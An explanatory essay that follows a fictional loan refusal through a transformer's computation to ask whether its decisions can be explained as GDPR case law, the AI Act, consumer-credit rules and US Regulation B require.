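# Can a transformer's decision about a person be explained well enough for the law?

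## How a transformer reaches a decision about a person

Computer systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A decision is automated if it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and no human takes a meaningful part in it. Laws in Europe and elsewhere entitle that person to some explanation. A decision is fairly easy to explain if the system is a list of written rules or a table of points, because someone can look up which rule applied. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities for the next token. Their decisions are much harder to explain, because nobody writes down the rules that make one next token more probable than another. Following one decision from beginning to end makes it easier to judge whether anyone can still explain what a transformer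 decides about a person.

The following case and its numbers are fictional. Anna Brandt asks her bank for a loan of 12,000 euros. Her file is about a page of text. Most of it is unremarkable (income, rent, some savings), but two facts are unfavourable: she missed a credit-card payment last year, and she has been in her present job for only five months. The bank's software appends an instruction to answer with the single word "approve" or "refuse", then passes the text to a language model. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.69. The bank refuses whenever that probability is above 0.5, so Brandt gets no loan.

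A model that predicts the next word can make decisions without any special machinery. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2025), the model receives a sentence about liking Jackie Chan, followed by the beginning of a statement about the sentence's sentiment. The next word it produces is treated as its decision.

### From the file to a probability

The software first splits the file into tokens. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and that number identifies one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer of 2017). In the simplest designs, the model then adds a vector for the token's position,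 because otherwise "payment" would start with the same vector in line 3 and line 20.

At this stage the vector for "payment" carries nothing from the words around it. It holds the same information in "has missed a payment" as in "has never missed a payment", which for a lender is rather a problem. Attention is the step that brings the context in. In their 2025 draft of the chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a weighted sum with many complications. For the token at position i, the model multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of parameters to get a "query", q_i. It multiplies the vector of every token j, up to and including i, by two other matrices to get a "key", k_j, and a "value", v_j. It then computes

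score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. A function with the name softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum to one. The model adds up the values v_j with these weights, and the result (after one more matrix) goes into the running vector at position i. "Payment" can therefore take in something from "never", provided that training has produced matrices that give "never" a high weight at that point. Each layer runs several of these computations, or attention heads, side by side. The 2017 model had eight per layer.

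A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one interpretation of this layer as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what each detector contributes when its pattern appears.

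Attention and feed-forward layers together make a block, and large models stack 12 to 96 blocks or more. Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another. The answer comes from the vector at the last position, so whatever Brandt's missed payment contributes has to get there through attention, over many blocks, mixing with everything else in her file.

At the last position, the model multiplies the finished vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The bank's software keeps only the scores for "refuse" and "approve". Suppose these are 5.1 and 4.3. Softmax converts them into probabilities that depend only on their difference, 0.8. Since e^0.8 is about 2.23, "refuse" is about 2.23 times as probable as "approve", and its probability is 2.23 / (2.23 + 1) = 0.69. With two options, as *Attention with Markov* (2024) notes,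 softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the same probability can be written as 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)).

A chat program often draws the next word at random according to such probabilities, and might then print "approve" for Brandt 31 times in 100. Her bank avoids the random draw by comparing the probability with 0.5. It also doesn't use a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer.

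The bank can run the same model on altered copies of the file. It removes the missed payment by substituting a clean credit-card record, and the short employment by substituting six years in the job. The rest of the file stays the same.

| Unfavourable facts in the file | Lead for "refuse" | Probability of "refuse" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and short employment | 0.8 | 0.69 | Refuse |
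| Missed payment alone | 0.2 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| Short employment alone | −0.4 | 0.40 | Approve |
| Neither | −1.4 | 0.20 | Approve |

In this model, the effect of a missed payment depends on what else is in the file, whereas an old-fashioned points table would deduct the same amount every time. In an otherwise clean file, the missed payment moves the lead by 1.6, from −1.4 to 0.2. In a file that already shows a short employment, it moves the lead by 1.2.

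### Where a rule about missed payments would be

The model's code contains no rule about missed payments. It multiplies matrices, adds vectors and applies softmax, and the same lines run whatever the text is about. People at the bank wrote the closing instruction and the 0.5 threshold, but neither mentions payments. They could have included a lending policy in the instruction, which would have put a written rule in the input, but nothing in the code would make the model apply it.

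Everything else is in the model's numbers, which are of two kinds, parameters and activations. A parameter (or weight) is a number that training fixes and the model then uses in every computation. Llama 3.1 405B, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion of them. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each miss an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Later stages adjust the same parameters using instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers, but no stage requires anyone to specify how the model should treat credit-card payments.

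An activation is a number that the model computes while processing a particular text. Examples include the entries of the vector for "payment" after the tenth block, the attention weights, and the 5.1 for "refuse". The model uses the same parameters to process Brandt's file and her neighbour's file, but the activations differ.

Chris Olah helped found mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify a network's computations from its weights and activations. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the parameters to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but which has lost the variable names a programmer would rely on. It compares the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A parameter only describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so nobody can say what it means without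 first knowing what the activations on either side of it stand for.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that each set of parameter values corresponds to a particular algorithm for computing next-token probabilities. So a definite procedure still leads from Brandt's file to 0.69, and the table suggests that it responds to her circumstances fairly sensibly, though it is not divided into units like "payment" and "job".

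One can even split the lead of 0.8 into parts. Every component adds its output to a running total, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum, with one term for each attention head, each feed-forward layer and the original token vector. In Brandt's case, the sum might begin with 0.03 from one head and −0.01 from another and continue through every block. The arithmetic would be correct but useless to her, because no term is labelled with a fact from her file.

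In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets the customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas a generative model contains "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow perform the task. When such a model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose certain words over others. Researchers have since traced some computations inside models, so "nobody knows" is too strong as a general claim, but it is about right for what the bank's staff could tell Brandt by opening the model file.

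### Causes and justifications

Brandt wants to know why her own file came out at 0.69, while a supervisor inspecting the bank wants to know how the model treats loan files in general. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls an account of a single output a local explanation and an account of the whole model a global explanation. It formally defines a local explanation as a simpler function that closely matches the model for inputs near the one in question but may be quite wrong further away.

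Knowing how a model behaves in general is not enough to determine what it will decide in a particular case. At Brandt's bank, short employment makes a refusal more probable, whichever other fact the file contains. Yet an applicant with short employment and nothing else against her gets the loan.

In ordinary speech, people often confuse the causes of a decision with its justification. A cause helped to produce the output, whereas a justification is a reason that makes the decision acceptable. Suppose the bank's written policy allows it to refuse anyone with less than a year in the job. Having only five months of employment would then fully justify refusing Brandt, but it is much weaker as a cause, because it raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.69 and the bank would have refused her without it. A cause can also fail to justify a decision. If the name of her street had raised the score, it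 would be a cause, but the bank would hardly want to defend it as a reason in a letter.

Refusal letters tend to give reasons that would justify the decision, but these may not be the reasons the model reached it. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives a hypothetical letter that refuses a mortgage because the applicant had a low credit score and high debts relative to income. Those are reasonable grounds for a person or a model to refuse a loan, but the letter doesn't establish that the model relied on them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, notes that the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision.

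Nobody can read the actual reason for a transformer's output off its parameters, so most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A letter to Brandt that cited her short employment as the decisive fact would be plausible but, going by the table, unfaithful.

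### Language models in real decisions

Brandt's bank is not a typical lender. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that in credit-scoring research, the best results on standard tests come from gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and from combinations of such models. Researchers are also starting to use language models. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) found 60 papers from 2020 to 2025 on estimating credit risk with them. It lists analyst reports and corporate disclosures as typical texts, which are quite different from a private person's loan file.

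Researchers have also proposed using the language model to explain decisions made by another system. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examines two forms of this. In one, the language model receives a ranking of the factors that influenced a credit model's decision and has to report it accurately. In the other, it has to work out the ranking itself. The approach is attractive because neither loan officers nor applicants read tables of scores. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the danger is that language models write fluently whether or not the text has any basis in what they received, and that people find a fluent but baseless rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

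Public authorities are also experimenting. A model could, for example, draft the whole decision on a building permit, including the reasons, and an official would then check it.

These papers and trials do not establish how many lenders, employers or offices already use a language model to decide a person's case. The number might be small in high-stakes finance. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies hold back there partly because they cannot fully bound the errors of a system they do not understand. He saw a more direct obstacle in mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

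## What the law requires an explanation to tell the person

Brandt's bank is in the European Union, so she can start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, and the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use her data. Her position depends mostly on Article 22, which restricts automated decisions, and Article 15(1)(h), which entitles her to information about them.

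Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. In practice the right is a ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

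Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller whether it makes decisions of this kind about them. If so, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information in the notice a controller gives around the time it obtains the data. At that point nobody has decided anything about Brandt, so the notice can only describe the procedure in general terms. She can make a request under Article 15 after the refusal, when there is a result to explain.

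The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have, but not in any of these provisions. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the national courts, have settled much of that argument.

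### When a score counts as a decision

Lawyers usually refer to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. The agency calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did.

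OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that were right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a probability can itself be a decision if the company that receives the probability "draws strongly" on it. This test was met because the German court had found that a bank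 refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

Brandt's bank runs the model and applies the threshold itself, with no separate agency involved. If the bank added a clerk who saw the 0.69 and could overrule the model, but nearly always went along with it, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the probability would still be the decision. This is not certain, because the Court relied partly on the fact that two separate companies were involved. National courts have considered this kind of human involvement more directly. In April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human contribution to some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

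The Amsterdam cases also raised the question of how to read Article 15(1)(h), which requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies. The words "at least" could allow for a duty in other cases too, including decisions in which a human takes a real part, but the text does not make this clear.

A bank that licenses a language model from an AI company faces a further difficulty. Like OQ's lender, it would be using a number without knowing how it was calculated. In OQ's case, SCHUFA had a list of the elements and weightings it used but declined to share it. The developer of a transformer has the model's parameters but no such list.

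### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more.

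Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019. The court noted that the company had told CK little about how it reached her score, except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further. When CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the council refused, saying the company had already done enough. CK then sued the council, and the Vienna court hearing that case had to work out what information Dun & Bradstreet still had to give her.

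The information she had received lacked detail, and there were clear signs that it was also wrong. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
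- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. With all of this information, she could have recalculated her own score and seen whether the company was using that rule.

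The Court of Justice instead began by comparing the language versions of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish, while the English and German words can refer to intelligibility or to value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. "Logic" was similarly broad, since the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

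A person has the right to put her view and contest the decision, and she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU therefore found that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for that person. An Advocate General, the member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges decide, had taken the same position in *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), and the Court followed it.

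According to the Court, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. Article 12(1) also requires the explanation, like all such communications, to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

On this basis, the Court held that a controller cannot comply by simply sending the person a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In Brandt's case, the bank could in principle print each multiplication between her file and the 0.69, but the printout would fail this test even though it would be perfectly accurate. The bank also can't use complexity as an excuse, because the Court held that complicated operations do not relieve a controller of the duty to explain.

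The judgment is less definite about what a sufficient explanation looks like. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the system used them, which is a much more demanding requirement, but a press release is not binding. As an example, the CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

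Brandt's bank could write a letter of that kind. It could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her credit-card record had been clean, but would still have refused if she had been in her job for six years and had missed the same payment. Both statements are correct, and she can understand them without knowing what a transformer is.

As for the two conflicting assessments, CK was entitled to see the profile the operator had relied on. If it differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference, particularly how it had reached the result it actually used.

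### What a company may keep secret

Both credit companies had relied on trade secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula may well qualify. According to recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property, but the result should not be a refusal to give the person any information at all.

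The CJEU requires a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

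So the company can no longer decide for itself what to keep secret. That helps someone like CK, whose opponent had a formula and didn't want to show it. It would help Brandt less, because her bank could give a judge the whole model in confidence and the judge would still not find a rule about missed payments in it.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

The Court requires an explanation to be both true and intelligible. The words "actually applied" almost certainly mean that it must be true, and the facts of CK's case support this reading. She had received a score and a statement about equal weighting, which were simple enough but apparently had little to do with the refusal. The Court said the company had to explain the real assessment.

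For a points table, a list of the points a person lost would meet both demands. For a transformer the two demands conflict, because any intelligible explanation leaves out nearly all of the computation, and somebody has to show that what remains is still correct. The judges did not have to face this problem, because neither judgment concerned a transformer. SCHUFA used what the Court describes as mathematical and statistical procedures, and the expert's list of factors, values and intervals in CK's case describes something close to a points table.

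On a strict reading of the judgment, a bank that cannot give an explanation that is both true and simple may not automate the decision with that system. The statement that complexity is no excuse supports this reading. On a more lenient reading, the bank may simplify as much as it likes, as long as what it says is correct. The Court's example about changes in the data fits the lenient reading better. It describes how the system behaves rather than how it works inside, and anyone with access to the system can test it by changing the data and running the system again.

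The Court said that such information could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but did not say that it would always amount to a full account of the procedure and principles. A bank that sent Brandt the two sentences about her payment and her job would have a respectable argument, but would be unwise to treat the point as decided.

The judgment is weakest on whether a person can check the explanation she is given. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether it is accurate, meaning that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU answered this together with other questions, and its answer includes no right to find this out. It observed that a person can check whether the data about her are correct, but Brandt could confirm that the bank has the right date for her missed payment without learning whether the payment affected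 the decision.

The judgment therefore only partly helps people who want to contest decisions. CK found out that something was wrong only because the company sent her a good score after a refusal. If it had sent a low score and a plausible but invented reason, she would probably have believed it. A short explanation in plain language also suits a layperson reading alone, but people who contest decisions often have help from a lawyer, a union or an expert, and an expert could do much more with the formula. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough. It did not rule out providing one as well, but it gave people no clear right to it.

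In the Court's defence, there are other safeguards besides the letter to the person. A supervisory authority can obtain all the information it needs from the company under Article 58 of the GDPR, and a court can order the company to disclose information to it. An authority could rerun Brandt's file with a clean card record to see whether the model approves it. But someone would first have to suspect a problem, and a convincing letter gives no reason for suspicion.

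### The Dutch draft guidance

The judgments leave companies to work out what to write. To help with this, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026. They cover what an explanation must contain, when the organisation must give it and how it should present it (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). The authority's examples of where automated decisions are spreading include online car hire and loan assessments (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026). The guidelines are for both public and private organisations (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation*, 2026).

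Language models are part of the reason for the guidance. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop the authority held during the consultation, refers to the growing use of large language models in workplace software and the serious risks that opaque systems pose to transparency. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the authority said it would publish the guidance later in 2026. A regulator's guidance shows how it intends to apply the law, so a Dutch bank has good reason to follow it, but the courts ultimately decide what the GDPR means.

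### Other European duties

Besides the GDPR, Brandt could get help from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 of the Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits.

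Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If a clerk at the bank really weighed each application using the model's output, Brandt might lose her rights under Article 22 but still have her right under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The person also gets a different explanation. The organisation must give clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could easily describe its model's role by saying that the software produced a probability and the bank refused the loan because it was above 0.5. That is true, but it doesn't explain to Brandt why the probability was 0.69. It is debatable whether the "main elements of the decision" include the facts that moved the probability. A recital to the Act supports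 including them, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

A person who relies on Article 86 today should expect a dispute about whether it applies yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on Annex III high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so arguably the Omnibus did not delay it. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties.

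For a loan like Brandt's, the recast Consumer Credit Directive will be more useful. It applies from 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights are close to those under the GDPR as the Court now reads it, but the consumer does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated before she can rely on them.

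Public authorities have had to explain their decisions for much longer. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, and national law imposes similar duties on national authorities. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires the written reasons for a decision to include the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to take it. An office that refuses a building permit has to identify the rule that prevents approval and the facts about the building that make the rule apply.

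These reasons are supposed to be the authority's real grounds as well as a legal justification. If a language model drafts the refusal and the official signs it without examining it, the letter may state grounds on which nobody based the decision. German law makes this problem worse by allowing an authority that issues decisions with the help of automatic systems to omit the reasons if the circumstances of the individual case do not require them.

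### The American approach

American lenders have a narrower duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

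The regulation's official interpretations require a lender that uses a scoring system to give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and it must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant would not see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. An American bank whose model counted the age of an applicant's car against her would have to tell her so, but not how or why it counted against her.

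The interpretations also describe how to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. It can also use the average for all applicants, or another method that gives substantially similar results. These methods work well for a table of points, but Brandt's bank has no points to compare because its model does not deduct a fixed amount for each fact. The requirement that a factor was "actually scored" also rules out few factors, since the model processes every word she submits.

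The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on credit refusals by complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of its guidance documents on many subjects. The withdrawals do not allow lenders to send vaguer letters, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its official interpretations.

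Some states are going further. Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending, in which the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A consumer can ask for an explanation of the system's logic that is detailed enough for her to understand how it processed her personal information. She can also ask how the business used the output. These rights are closer to Article 15 of the GDPR than to Regulation B. Borrowers may gain little, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Job applicants are likely to benefit more.

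Colorado's rules are also due in January 2027. The original version, enacted in 2024, combined the two approaches. A person who received an adverse decision would have learned the principal reasons, as under Regulation B, and how and to what degree the AI system had contributed, which resembles Article 86 of the AI Act.

These duties differ enough that one letter might satisfy one law and not another.

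| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including some scores | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on output from listed high-risk systems, even if a human decides | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
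| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic, and a review |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 39 | Written administrative decisions, with exceptions | The main factual and legal grounds |
| Regulation B (US) | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |
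| California's rules | Significant decisions that technology takes in place of humans | The logic of the system and the use made of its output |

A letter that said only "You missed a credit-card payment last year" would be correct for Brandt, and an American lender could make a good case that it meets Regulation B. In Europe it would probably not be enough, because it omits the procedure and the model's role. A letter that described the model and the threshold in detail but left out the missed payment would fail in both places.

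### Four requirements

The laws do not share a single test, but an explanation of a transformer's decision can be measured against four requirements that most of them support in some form:

- It must be specific to the person. The GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it, requires an explanation of the result in her own case, and Regulation B requires the specific reasons for refusing her. The Consumer Credit Directive refers to the assessment of her creditworthiness, the AI Act to the main elements of the decision, and German administrative law to the grounds for that decision.
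- It must be true to the procedure applied. The clearest support is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, with its "actually applied", and in the official interpretations of Regulation B, which demand the actual reasons. German administrative law likewise asks for the grounds that led the authority to decide. The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive do not spell this out, though it is hard to see how a false explanation could be a meaningful one.
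- It must be intelligible. Article 12 of the GDPR requires plain language, the Consumer Credit Directive a clear and comprehensible explanation, and the AI Act a clear and meaningful one. Regulation B is weaker here, because the applicant need not be able to see why a factor matters.
- It must be sufficient to contest the decision. For the Court of Justice this is the main purpose of the explanation under the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive couples the explanation with a right to a review, the recitals to the AI Act refer to the exercise of rights, and the reasons for an administrative decision give a person something to appeal against. Regulation B gives the applicant reasons but no right to have the lender reconsider.

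## Why neither the number of parameters nor the parameters explain a decision

AI companies often advertise a model by its number of parameters. Suppose Brandt's bank mentions in its letter that its model has 8 billion parameters. That number is the same for her and for every applicant who got a loan, so it can't explain why the bank refused her and not them.

The number of parameters doesn't determine how the model decides. In the bank's model, as in many others, the last matrix is separate from the embedding matrix and has one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose an engineer swaps the row for "approve" with the row for "refuse". "Refuse" now scores 4.3 and "approve" 5.1, so the probability of a refusal falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and Brandt gets her loan. For an applicant with a clean card record and six years in the job, the probability of a refusal rises from 0.20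 to 0.80, and the bank turns him down. Every other decision flips as well, because the swap turns a refusal probability of p into 1 − p. The model still has 8 billion parameters with the same values, but several thousand of those values are in different places.

### What the count indicates

The number of parameters does give an engineer a good idea of the hardware a model needs. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters occupy 16 gigabytes of memory. The count also gives a rough idea of how much computation each token requires, and a very rough idea of what the model can do.

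European law requires developers to disclose the number of parameters, but not to applicants like Brandt. Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online navigator, includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the technical documentation of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's text of Article 53, the developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities if they request it. The Commission's text of Annex XII also includes the number in the information that developers must give to companies building the model into their own AI systems, and the bank may well be one of those companies.

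The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose if they were trained in the usual way on a large amount of data. In practice, the Commission goes by the amount of computation used in training. The FAQ sets an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations, which it describes as typical for a model with one billion parameters. Such a number helps a regulator decide which developers to supervise, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to appeal against a refusal.

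### Sending her every parameter

The bank could instead send Brandt the closing instruction, the threshold and all 8 billion parameters. The Court of Justice has already held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation. This one would fail even though it is in a sense complete, since anyone with that information and her file could calculate the 0.69.

Reading the parameters at one per second would take her about 250 years. The calculation would take longer. Most parameters are entries in matrices, and for each token the model multiplies each entry by an activation and adds the result to a running total. That makes about two operations per parameter per token in a dense model, which is one that uses all its parameters for every token. For a loan file of 2,000 tokens, rather longer than Brandt's, the total is

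2 × 8,000,000,000 × 2,000 = 32,000,000,000,000

or 32 trillion operations, without counting the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads. A person doing one operation per second would need about a million years.

Length is only part of the problem. Brandt could hire an expert whose computer would go through the numbers in far less than a minute, but the expert still wouldn't know which numbers concern missed payments.

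One reason is that a model rarely keeps a fact in one place. Researchers call a property that the activations represent, such as a missed payment, a feature. A unit is a single position in a list of activations. It would be convenient if each feature had its own unit, but a feature usually spreads over many units, and each unit takes part in many features. A tiny invented model with two units, A and B, is enough to show the consequence. A missed payment adds 2 to unit A and 1 to unit B. Short employment adds 1 to each. The model then multiplies A by a weight of 0.6 and B by a weight of 0.4, and adds the results to the lead for "refuse":

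- missed payment: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6
- short employment: 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0

These are the effects each fact has at Brandt's bank in an otherwise clean file. But neither 1.6 nor 1.0 appears among the weights, and 0.6 isn't the penalty for a missed payment, because the same weight also carries part of the effect of short employment. An expert would first have to find out which combination of units stands for which fact. Methods exist for extracting features from activations, but the parameter file doesn't include their results.

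The position of a parameter in the file is no help. Between its two matrices, a feed-forward layer has a row of hidden units. Each hidden unit k has a list of incoming weights, w_k, and a list of outgoing weights, u_k. If x is the vector that enters the layer and f is the simple non-linear function, then the layer computes

u_1 f(w_1 · x) + u_2 f(w_2 · x) + u_3 f(w_3 · x) + …

The model sums the contributions of the hidden units in a layer, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. An engineer could therefore swap hidden units 1 and 2, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the model would give the same output for every possible file. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and real layers have thousands of units.

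The size of a single weight can be just as arbitrary. If f sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the engineer can double all the weights into a hidden unit and halve all the weights out of it, again without changing the output.

The rows of a points table can also be put in any order, but each row keeps its label, such as "missed payment in the last year". Nobody wrote such labels for the model's hidden units.

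### Two parameters that do explain

The draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority includes a model whose parameters are a perfectly good explanation. As PPC Land reports, it predicts house prices in the city of Groningen with the formula

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × surface area in square metres

The formula predicts a price of 500,000 euros for a house of 80 square metres and 550,000 for one of 90. If the owner of the smaller house asks why her neighbour's prediction is 50,000 euros higher, the answer is that the neighbour's house has ten more square metres, at 5,000 euros each. She can measure her own house, check the arithmetic and object if the company has the area wrong. The formula is so short that it might even satisfy the Court as an explanation.

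The authority names three characteristics that make such a model readable, according to PPC Land. The output changes in proportion to the input (linearity), it always moves in the same direction (monotony), and few factors interact. Brandt's model isn't linear, since a missed payment counts for less if she is also new in her job. It might be monotone, since each unfavourable fact makes a refusal more probable in all four versions of her file, but four versions of one file are not much evidence about a model that accepts any text.

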